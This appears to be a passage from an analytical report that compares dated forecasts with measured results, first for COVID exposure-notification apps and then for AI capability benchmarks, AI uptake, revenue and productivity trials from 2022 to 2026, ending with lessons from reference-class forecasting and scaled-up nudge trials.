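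The apps whose effects were measured well probably performed better than most. Elder and colleagues say that Washington's system had higher adoption than most in the United States, and the NHS app had high uptake by European standards. A health authority with the staff and data to evaluate its app was also more able to run it well. The table has no estimate of infections averted for France, where uptake missed the forecast by the widest margin. The typical ratio for effects across all countries may therefore be lower than the 0.4 to 1.2 found in Washington, the Netherlands, and England and Wales.

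The record is good enough for rough corrections, but not for reliable margins of error. Surveys taken before launch overstated the share of people who would use an app, and dividing their figures by about three would have brought most of them closer to actual use. That correction would still have been far too small for France and too large for Britain. For forecasts of an app's effect at a known level of uptake, the central correction is much smaller, perhaps a cut of a third, and it is based on three places and mostly on one family of models.

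## 2022 to 2026: forecasts of AI deployment compared with results

Scoring an AI forecast, like scoring an app forecast, requires a dated prediction and a later measurement of the outcome. Many well-known claims lack that measurement. In April 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that AI would do perhaps half the development on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Meta does not seem to have published a figure that would show whether he was right.

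Some of the forecasts that have results are about capability, meaning what an AI system can do on a test. Others are about uptake, meaning how much people use AI, and a few are about its effect in use, such as how much faster people work with it. For an exposure-notification app, the matching quantities would be how well phones detect each other, how many people use the app, and how many infections it prevents.

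### The 2022 tournament and the mathematics olympiad

The largest comparison of capability forecasts with results is the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In 2022 the institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by the time of the comparison.

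Four of the 38 questions were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual results would be.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
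| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and its problems require full proofs. Superforecasters gave AI about a 1 in 43 chance of the gold-medal result it achieved in 2025. A year later, several AI systems got full marks.

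Unlike almost all of the app forecasts, these came with probabilities, so in principle one can check their calibration in the strict sense. All four results beat expectations. If the questions had been independent, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the questions, like the app surveys, were far from independent, because rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four, and are much weaker evidence of bad forecasting than four independent misses would be.

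The same forecasters were too hopeful about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. General doubt about new technology therefore doesn't explain why they underestimated AI. One reason for the difference may be that somebody has to finance and build large plants for carbon capture, whereas a benchmark score needs only one good model and one successful run.

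Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assume nothing changes, or extend the current trend. Combining everyone's answers made the forecasts much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

### Other capability forecasts before 2025

An earlier experiment had much the same result. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH, MMLU and other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest off. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, were the best calibrated. Steinhardt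 had the advantage of making his forecasts in July 2022, after seeing how badly the first year's had turned out.

An analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores but overestimated other signs of progress, including computing power and the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. Still, the pattern resembles that of the 2022 tournament, where people underestimated test scores and overestimated technologies that had to be built at scale.

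### Closer forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the 421 responses, compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column shows the result divided by the forecast, as for the apps.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Ratio |
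|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.32 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

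These forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2022. Two were almost exact, one was slightly high, and only the Cybench forecast was far off. The ratios slightly understate the errors, because a score that starts at 35% and cannot exceed 100% leaves limited room for a large ratio. The Cybench forecast looks worse when measured by improvement, since the forecasters expected the score to rise by 27 percentage points and it rose by 47.

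Some of the forecasts' accuracy came from information that arrived while the survey was open. During that time, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after releasing the survey. Anyone who answered after o3's result had a much smaller increase to predict.

The forecasters were also unusual. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so expecting fast progress doesn't seem to explain why the group did well. The forecasts also covered only the next year, which probably helped.

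According to Epoch AI, forecasters missed on Cybench partly because many thought AI developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since that would draw scrutiny. A similar problem affected questions on how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models, because forecasters had to predict what the company would decide as well as what the models could do. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Forecasters also gave a 40% chance of a higher rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved.

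Capability forecasts have not become reliably accurate since. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. In one round, the experts forecast a score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Soon after that survey closed, and before 2026 had properly begun, a model scored 33%, or 2.4 times the forecast, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a round held in April and May 2026, both groups expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

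### Uptake: the share of working hours

LEAP also provides one of the few uptake forecasts that researchers can check against a regular national survey. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The panel's shorter-range forecasts were 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, as quoted in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* on the prediction-market site Manifold Markets.

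The results come from a quarterly survey in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a representative sample of working-age Americans how much they use AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their figures for the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The figure for August 2025 comes second-hand from AI CERTs, a certification company.

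| Period | LEAP experts' forecast | Measured share of US work hours |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2% (the starting figure the experts saw) | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 4% | 5.7% (August) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | None | 6.3% |
| 2027 | 8% | Not yet known |
| 2030 | 18% | Not yet known |

The result for 2025 was about 1.4 times the forecast. But the experts were working from a 2% estimate for 2024 that was also too low. It came from an early version of the economists' paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

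The experts expected AI-assisted hours to double by 2025, but they rose by about 40%. If the experts had seen the 4.1% figure and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast about 8%, and the ratio of actual to forecast hours would have been 0.7. They underestimated the level of use and overestimated its growth. These errors require opposite corrections, so anyone who wants to correct the panel's next forecast has to decide which one to correct.

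The longer forecasts can't be checked yet. If the share of work hours keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each quarter, it will reach about 8% at the end of 2027, as the experts forecast, but only about 12% at the end of 2030. If it instead keeps growing by roughly 28% a year, it will reach about 19% at the end of 2030. The experts' forecast of 18% for 2030 is therefore close to the second projection but well above the first. Members of the public expected 10% in the same survey.

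As with the NHS app, the uptake figure depends heavily on what is counted. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Measured by work hours instead of people, the figure is 6.3%, because most users spend only a small part of the week with it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds a similar pattern across job tasks. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do them use AI, but that share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks. A forecast that "40% of workers will use AI" and a forecast that "AI will assist with 6% of work" could therefore both be right for the same country and month.

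### Revenue and public concern

Revenue also measures uptake, because it reflects what people and companies pay for. The 421 forecasters whose answers Epoch AI analysed expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast.

Here too the forecasters saw an outdated starting figure. The survey put total revenue at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. With the correct figure, the forecast would still have been too low. The forecasters expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. They underestimated revenue growth even though they expected unusually fast AI progress.

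AI-assisted work hours grew more slowly than experts had assumed, while AI revenue grew faster than enthusiasts had expected. The two measures can diverge, so neither is a good substitute for the other. Revenue is worldwide and includes sales outside work, and a software company that runs AI agents all day may pay far more than an office where people occasionally ask a chatbot for help.

The same forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a small round number, but some who gave high forecasts had expected job losses and safety fears to make the issue a higher priority for the public.

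### Who was writing 90% of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The first forecast was for June to September 2025, and the second was for March 2026.

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant the software industry's, the forecast failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported at the end of the six months that companies were using more AI-generated code but were far below 90%. There seems to be no comparable industry-wide figure for 2026, so it is impossible to say how late the forecast is or by how much it missed.

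Read more generously, the forecast applies only to Anthropic, whose programmers have early access to its models and a strong reason to use them. Even there, it seems not to have come true on time. In October 2025, news articles reported Amodei as saying that AI already wrote 90% of the company's code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, called that a fair summary of his remarks to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, but argued that the claim was untrue. Anthropic had not published a count for Redwood to use.

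Anthropic gave a firmer figure in a securities filing in October 2026, stating that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). If both Redwood Research and the filing are right, the company passed 90% between seven and eighteen months after the forecast, rather than within the predicted three to six.

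That is a fairly good forecast for one company but a poor one for the industry. For the company, the level was right and the date was wrong by a year at most, though many engineers at the time thought that level absurd for the near future. Most people who heard "the code" probably took it to mean everyone's code.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of the share of programmers' work that AI does. In the same answer, Amodei said people would still have to decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other programs, and whether its design was secure. If a programmer spends a day on those decisions and then has Claude write every line, the code counts as 100% AI-written. Nobody can work out from the filing's 90% how much time programmers saved.

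### METR's trial: faster in forecast, slower in fact

The clearest test of a forecast about AI's effect in use is a randomised trial by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who worked on large, established open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers had an average of five years' experience on their projects.

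Each programmer listed real tasks from the project that would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. Every programmer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so differences in skill between them could not produce the result. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

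Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. The table shows how long each group thought it would take with AI, and how long it took.

| Who estimated, and when | Minutes with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting | 61 | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, forecasting | 62 | 38% less |
| The programmers, before the tasks | 76 | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the study | 80 | 20% less |
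| Measured | 119 | 19% more |

Every group predicted a time saving, but the programmers took longer. The outside experts missed by almost 60 percentage points, more than the programmers did. One of the researchers said, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, that the forecasters had seen how experienced the participants were and were still far too optimistic.

The fourth row matters most for anyone who judges AI forecasts by asking users. After doing the work, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down. If METR had only surveyed them, it would have concluded that their forecast of a 24% speedup was nearly right. The ratio of result to forecast would have been 0.83, one of the best in these comparisons.

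The trial was small, and its participants knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most programmers. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and their high quality standards. A beginner, or someone starting a new program, might have saved time with the same tools. The researcher quoted by Willison also accepted that some skills with AI may come only after hundreds of hours of use, which the study could not test.

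The result also applies only to tools from early 2025, and newer ones are much better. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more recent models. The 10 who had taken part in the first study worked an estimated 18% faster with AI than without it, and the 47 newcomers worked an estimated 4% faster. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out the possibility that AI had no effect.

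METR (2026) regards even these figures as unreliable, because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understates the gain. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. METR thinks AI was likely speeding up programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

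Programmers were better at predicting which tasks AI would help with than how much it would help overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second experiment's data and estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest estimate for any one programmer was 25%, but this is probably partly luck because it is the largest of several dozen noisy estimates.

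In a METR survey reported in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR cautions that such answers may not reflect reality. If METR checks the forecast by asking the same people again, a match would show that their opinions are consistent, but the first trial showed that consistent opinions can be wrong.

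### Minutes saved in Whitehall and pay in Denmark

Two other large studies measured AI's effect in use, but neither included a dated forecast to score. They are still useful because forecasters often start from workers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

Late in 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that participants thought it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a standard working day. Because this figure is the participants' own estimate, multiplying it by the size of the civil service may not give a reliable forecast of the total gain.

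The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial with 1,000 licences over the same months and published *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot in the Department for Business and Trade* in 2025. Its evaluators also watched people carry out set tasks. Those with Copilot wrote emails and summaries somewhat faster and better, but analysed a spreadsheet more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, but they had collected little data on productivity, so this is only weak evidence against a gain.

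In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no detectable effect on earnings or hours. The researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

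The 3% time savings that workers reported may still be real. Someone who finishes a report an hour early may do more work, do it more carefully or take a longer break, and none of these changes this month's pay. But a forecaster cannot predict wages or employment from reported time savings without further evidence. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much work unaided, so the result is a poor guide to AI's effect on Danish wages and employment now.

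American workers report savings of a similar size. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, the time saved rose from 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, when workers used AI for 6.3% of their hours. If the 6.3% excludes the saved hours, workers believe that AI shortens the tasks they use it for by about a quarter. METR's programmers expected almost exactly that saving. American workers may well be right, since most of them use better tools and use them for different tasks, but their answers are estimates of their own time savings, the kind of evidence that misled the programmers.

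### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In November OpenAI published figures that give some idea of what such an intern can do. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

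Doubling the completion rate in seven months is fast progress. Whether agents that complete 46% of tasks count as interns depends on the definition, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a threshold in advance. A human intern who finished fewer than half of such tasks unaided might still be very useful if checking the results took little time. The figures don't include the time OpenAI's researchers spend checking, so they show what the agents can do in real work but not how much they speed up the research.

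The goal is also more like the Dutch government's 60% target than a survey forecast, because OpenAI announced it partly to direct its own effort. But OpenAI had more control over whether it succeeded. It could decide what to build, what to count as success, and when to announce it, while the Dutch health minister needed millions of people to install an app. Meeting a goal under OpenAI's conditions is some evidence that the company can predict its own engineering, but much weaker evidence about forecasts that depend on customers, employers or governments.

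### Which way the errors ran

Capability forecasts were mostly too low, with SWE-Bench Verified as the main exception. The errors were large in 2022 and small for most of the 2025 benchmarks, but large for LiveCodeBench Pro.

Forecasts of AI uptake erred in both directions. Forecasters underestimated revenue by about half. They also underestimated AI-assisted work hours, but overestimated how fast those hours would grow. Amodei expected AI-written code to arrive sooner than it did at Anthropic, and much sooner than it did elsewhere. The app surveys, by contrast, overestimated uptake in every country compared.

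Only one forecast of AI's effects in use was tested in a randomised trial. It predicted that AI would speed up work, but the trial found that AI slowed it down. The trial covered only 16 programmers, using tools that are now old, and METR's later data suggest a real but poorly measured gain in speed. OpenAI's goal is the only other case with both a date and a result, and the company says it met the goal on time.

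## What the app record can correct in forecasts of AI impact

Most surveys taken before a COVID app launched overstated its use by a factor of two to four, but applying the same correction to AI would sometimes make a forecast worse. For example, forecasters predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue at the end of 2025, and dividing their figure by three would have lowered it to about a sixth. Learning from the apps therefore requires finding out why each error arose and whether AI forecasts share the cause.

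### Where AI tools resemble the apps

People chose whether to install an exposure-notification app, and many workers can still choose how much to use a chatbot. Both technologies also depend on institutions. The apps needed health authorities to issue codes, and a drug that AI helps to discover still has to go through clinical trials. An app's warning or an AI system's advice also usually has no effect unless someone acts on it. For example, a warning prevented no infections if its recipient went to work as usual.

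The incentives are different. An exposure-notification app mostly protected other people, while its user bore the cost of staying at home. Someone who finishes a report early with AI benefits the same afternoon, so she is more likely to do what she told a survey she would do. (Her benefit is smaller if her manager responds by giving her another report.)

Uptake also affects the two technologies differently. An app covered an encounter only if both people had it, so halving uptake cut coverage to about a quarter. With most AI tools, halving the number of users should roughly halve the benefit, because each user gains whether or not colleagues use the tool. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, calls AI "a single-player technology" because a company that gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts. If companies adopt tools that work only when a whole team uses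 them, the benefit could again fall faster than uptake.

The apps also barely improved. Health authorities adjusted the settings, but the NHS app did much the same job in 2021 as in 2020. By contrast, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, task length grows 8- to 16-fold in a year, so people who answer a survey in January may be judging a much weaker tool than the one they will have in December.

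The apps lost most of their effect at steps that people had to carry out, such as quarantine, which an app could not do for its user. AI can sometimes do a whole task, which removes some of these human steps. For example, an AI agent can find a fault in a program, correct it and test the correction.

These differences affect how large the errors are more than where they can arise. A forecaster can reasonably use the app record as a list of things to check, but needs separate evidence before applying any of its numbers to AI.

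### Whether institutions set the pace

How much of the app record applies to AI depends partly on an older disagreement about how fast AI will change society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation more than the technology will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't think these delays are permanent, and want researchers to ask how testing could become faster.

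The opposing view is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will eliminate these delays. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* defends a version of this view. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks these systems could then overcome other bottlenecks, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

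AI Futures Project also argues, without relying on superintelligence, that the most aggressive adopters determine the speed of adoption. It was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which used hospitals as evidence of slow adoption. One example was a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project answers that doctors did not wait for their hospitals to buy a better tool, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

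The apps are little help against this argument. An enthusiastic minority could not make an exposure-notification app work, because most of the people they met did not have it. But a few heavy users of AI can achieve a lot by themselves, especially at AI companies, which have skilled staff, early access to new models and little regulation to slow them down. Williams cites a METR assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration.

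Outside the AI companies, the evidence is more favourable to Kapoor and his colleagues. Executives tell Mollick that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but that this has led to infighting and strain instead of a company-wide boom. These are only the executives' impressions. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster.

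Both sides could therefore be right about different kinds of organizations. The app record is a poor guide to how quickly an AI company will speed up its own research, but a better guide to how quickly a hospital or ministry will change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

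### One forecast for each step

The apps' modellers were about right on how often phones would detect each other but far too optimistic about how many people would quarantine. Someone who saw only the total effect could not have known which estimate was wrong. An AI forecast should therefore give separate figures for what the system can do, who will have it, how much they will use it, how much they will gain, and what their organisation will do with the gain.

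Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to impact into similar stages. Developers build a model, then a product around it. Users learn to work with the product, and organisations and laws change to suit it. The last stage is the hardest to predict because it often requires many parties to agree. They point out that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious to everyone.

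Splitting a forecast into steps can introduce errors. A forecaster who lowers the estimate for each of six steps by 10% to be safe cuts the total by 47% (0.9⁶ = 0.53). The steps can also depend on one another, and an AI agent may skip some of them. The forecaster should therefore compare the product of the steps with a measured total from a similar case, if one exists.

The most useful distinction is between capability and deployment, because forecasters have tended to underestimate the first and overestimate the second. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Mollick, betting markets had put the date of a proof at 2035 only weeks earlier. A forecaster who had learned from the apps to distrust technological promises, and so predicted an even later date, would have been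 less accurate.

The same contrast appears within a single forecast. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which he has conceded.

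Narayanan and Kapoor have also forecast AI's capabilities, predicting that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, argues that the essay has significant flaws and that people must acknowledge how great the changes from superintelligent AI may be. If AI beats trained people at both tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor will have underestimated the technology, as the superforecasters of 2022 did, but their argument about slow institutions could still hold.

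### Counting people, hours and use

The NHS app's uptake was 56% when measured as downloads among smartphone owners and 23% when measured as active users among the whole population. AI forecasts also rely on adoption figures that vary with what is counted. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Much of the other use was for work such as transcribing dictated notes. AI Futures Project cites a figure of 76% from a different survey with different questions, and each side uses the figure that suits its case.

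Forecasters should therefore specify the population, the date and the activity they are counting. For example, they could predict that by December 2027, 30% of practising doctors in the United States will ask an AI system about a diagnosis at least once a week. They could learn something if that prediction turned out to be wrong, whereas "half of doctors will use AI" is so vague that it could hardly be proved wrong.

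A forecast should also count active use instead of access. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but most of them may never use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on a given day. That figure dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about use now, but a forecaster who had equated access with use would have overestimated daily use by a factor of more than 100.

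Hours of use are a better measure than accounts, but they don't measure importance. AI Futures Project notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. Hours of use also exclude work that agents do unattended. A forecaster who cares about decisions or finished work should count those directly.

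### How far to discount what people say they will do

Forecasters usually need to discount survey answers about a product from people who have never used it. The app surveys support doing this, but their errors varied too much between countries to establish how large the discount should be.

*Reference-class forecasting* is a method for choosing such a discount. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people planning a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

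1. Find a group of similar past projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how their results were distributed.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, to recall how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum. The expert had known the relevant facts but had not used them in the first estimate.

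The method depends heavily on the choice of past cases. Flyvbjerg found that new railways carried on average 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, while roads carried 9.5% more traffic. A forecaster correcting a transport forecast would therefore halve it using the railway record but raise it slightly using the road record. The table adds some of the app and AI results.

| Past cases | Result divided by forecast |
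|---|---|
| Railway passengers (average) | 0.49 |
| Road traffic (average) | 1.10 |
| COVID app uptake, forecast from surveys | 0.06 to 0.60, median about a third |
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI, 2025 | 1.4 |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | 1.9 |

The apps are the closest match for a survey that asks office workers whether they would use a new AI assistant, because both forecasts rely on what people say about a product they haven't tried. The apps are a bad match for a forecast of AI revenue, where the AI rows are a better starting point, although two results make a very small reference class.

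Nineteen years of further research have mostly favoured the method. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reports that it usually beat conventional estimates of project costs. In one comparison, however, it did so only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Forecasters need a class narrow enough that its projects are alike but broad enough to include a useful number of them. This is especially difficult for new technologies. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so people estimating the cost of one have to look at other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

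A large discount can also lead people to reject good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The method would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building. An employer who divides every estimate of AI use by three runs the same risk.

The right correction also depends on why the forecast was wrong. Flyvbjerg separates honest optimism from *strategic misrepresentation*, where planners exaggerate on purpose to win approval. Past results can correct honest optimism fairly well. But if buyers routinely halve an AI company's claims, the company can double them. Cantarelli and colleagues report a similar concern about sponsors who adjust their first estimates because they expect a correction. The people who answered the app surveys had little reason to exaggerate, so we can't use their record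 to decide how far to discount a sales pitch.

### When a promising trial meets ordinary conditions

Forecasters often start from a trial instead of a survey, and expect the same result when many more people use the product. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) examined how well this holds for *nudges*, small changes such as a reminder or a clearer letter that steer people's choices without new rules or significant financial incentives. It compared 26 trials from academic journals with all 126 eligible trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such ideas for governments. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials, which covered more than 23 million people.

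Selective publication explains most of the sixfold gap between the effects of nudges reported in journals and the effects when governments use nudges widely. The typical nudge in the journals was tried on only 484 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points but not one of 1.4. In a trial of that size, a nudge that truly adds 1.4 points would look statistically significant only if chance raised the measured effect to about 4.4. Researchers and journals tend to leave insignificant results unpublished, so the published trials include too many in which chance inflated the effect.

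In the 2020 version of the paper, this selection could account for the whole gap. The published version, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), attributes about 70% of the gap to selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For instance, academics more often approached people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

The right correction to an AI trial's result therefore depends on how the result became public. If a company tries an assistant in 20 departments and publicises the best result, a forecaster should expect much less elsewhere. This correction doesn't apply if researchers announced their plan in advance and published whatever they found. Selection can also hide a benefit, as it probably did when programmers refused to join METR's second experiment because they might have to work without AI.

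Before releasing their results, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people to predict them. The table compares the median forecasts for the government trials with the result of 1.4 points.

| Who forecast | Forecast, percentage points | Result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 5.0 | 0.28 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 3.5 | 0.40 |
| Staff of nudge units | 1.95 | 0.72 |
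| Everyone | 4.0 | 0.35 |

The nudge units' staff did best, but not because they understood nudges better in general. They expected an effect of only 3.3 points in the journal trials, where the actual effect was 8.7. Each group seems to have assumed that the setting it knew was typical. Someone who has introduced AI tools in several ordinary offices may therefore forecast the next office better than a researcher who has read all the published trials.

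Experience seems to help only if somebody measures the results. The nudge units recorded the outcome of every trial, including the failures. METR's programmers had no such record and misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower.

### Measurement, ranges and targets

Many health authorities discovered after launch that they had not collected the data they needed to evaluate their apps. An organisation introducing an AI tool can avoid this by recording how long the work takes before the rollout, then giving the tool to teams in random order. Everyone gets it eventually, so fewer people will probably refuse to take part than in a trial that withholds it. Because the tool may improve during the rollout, the organisation should also record which version each team had. The product may be out of use by the time the results come out, but they will still show which of the forecast's steps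 was wrong.

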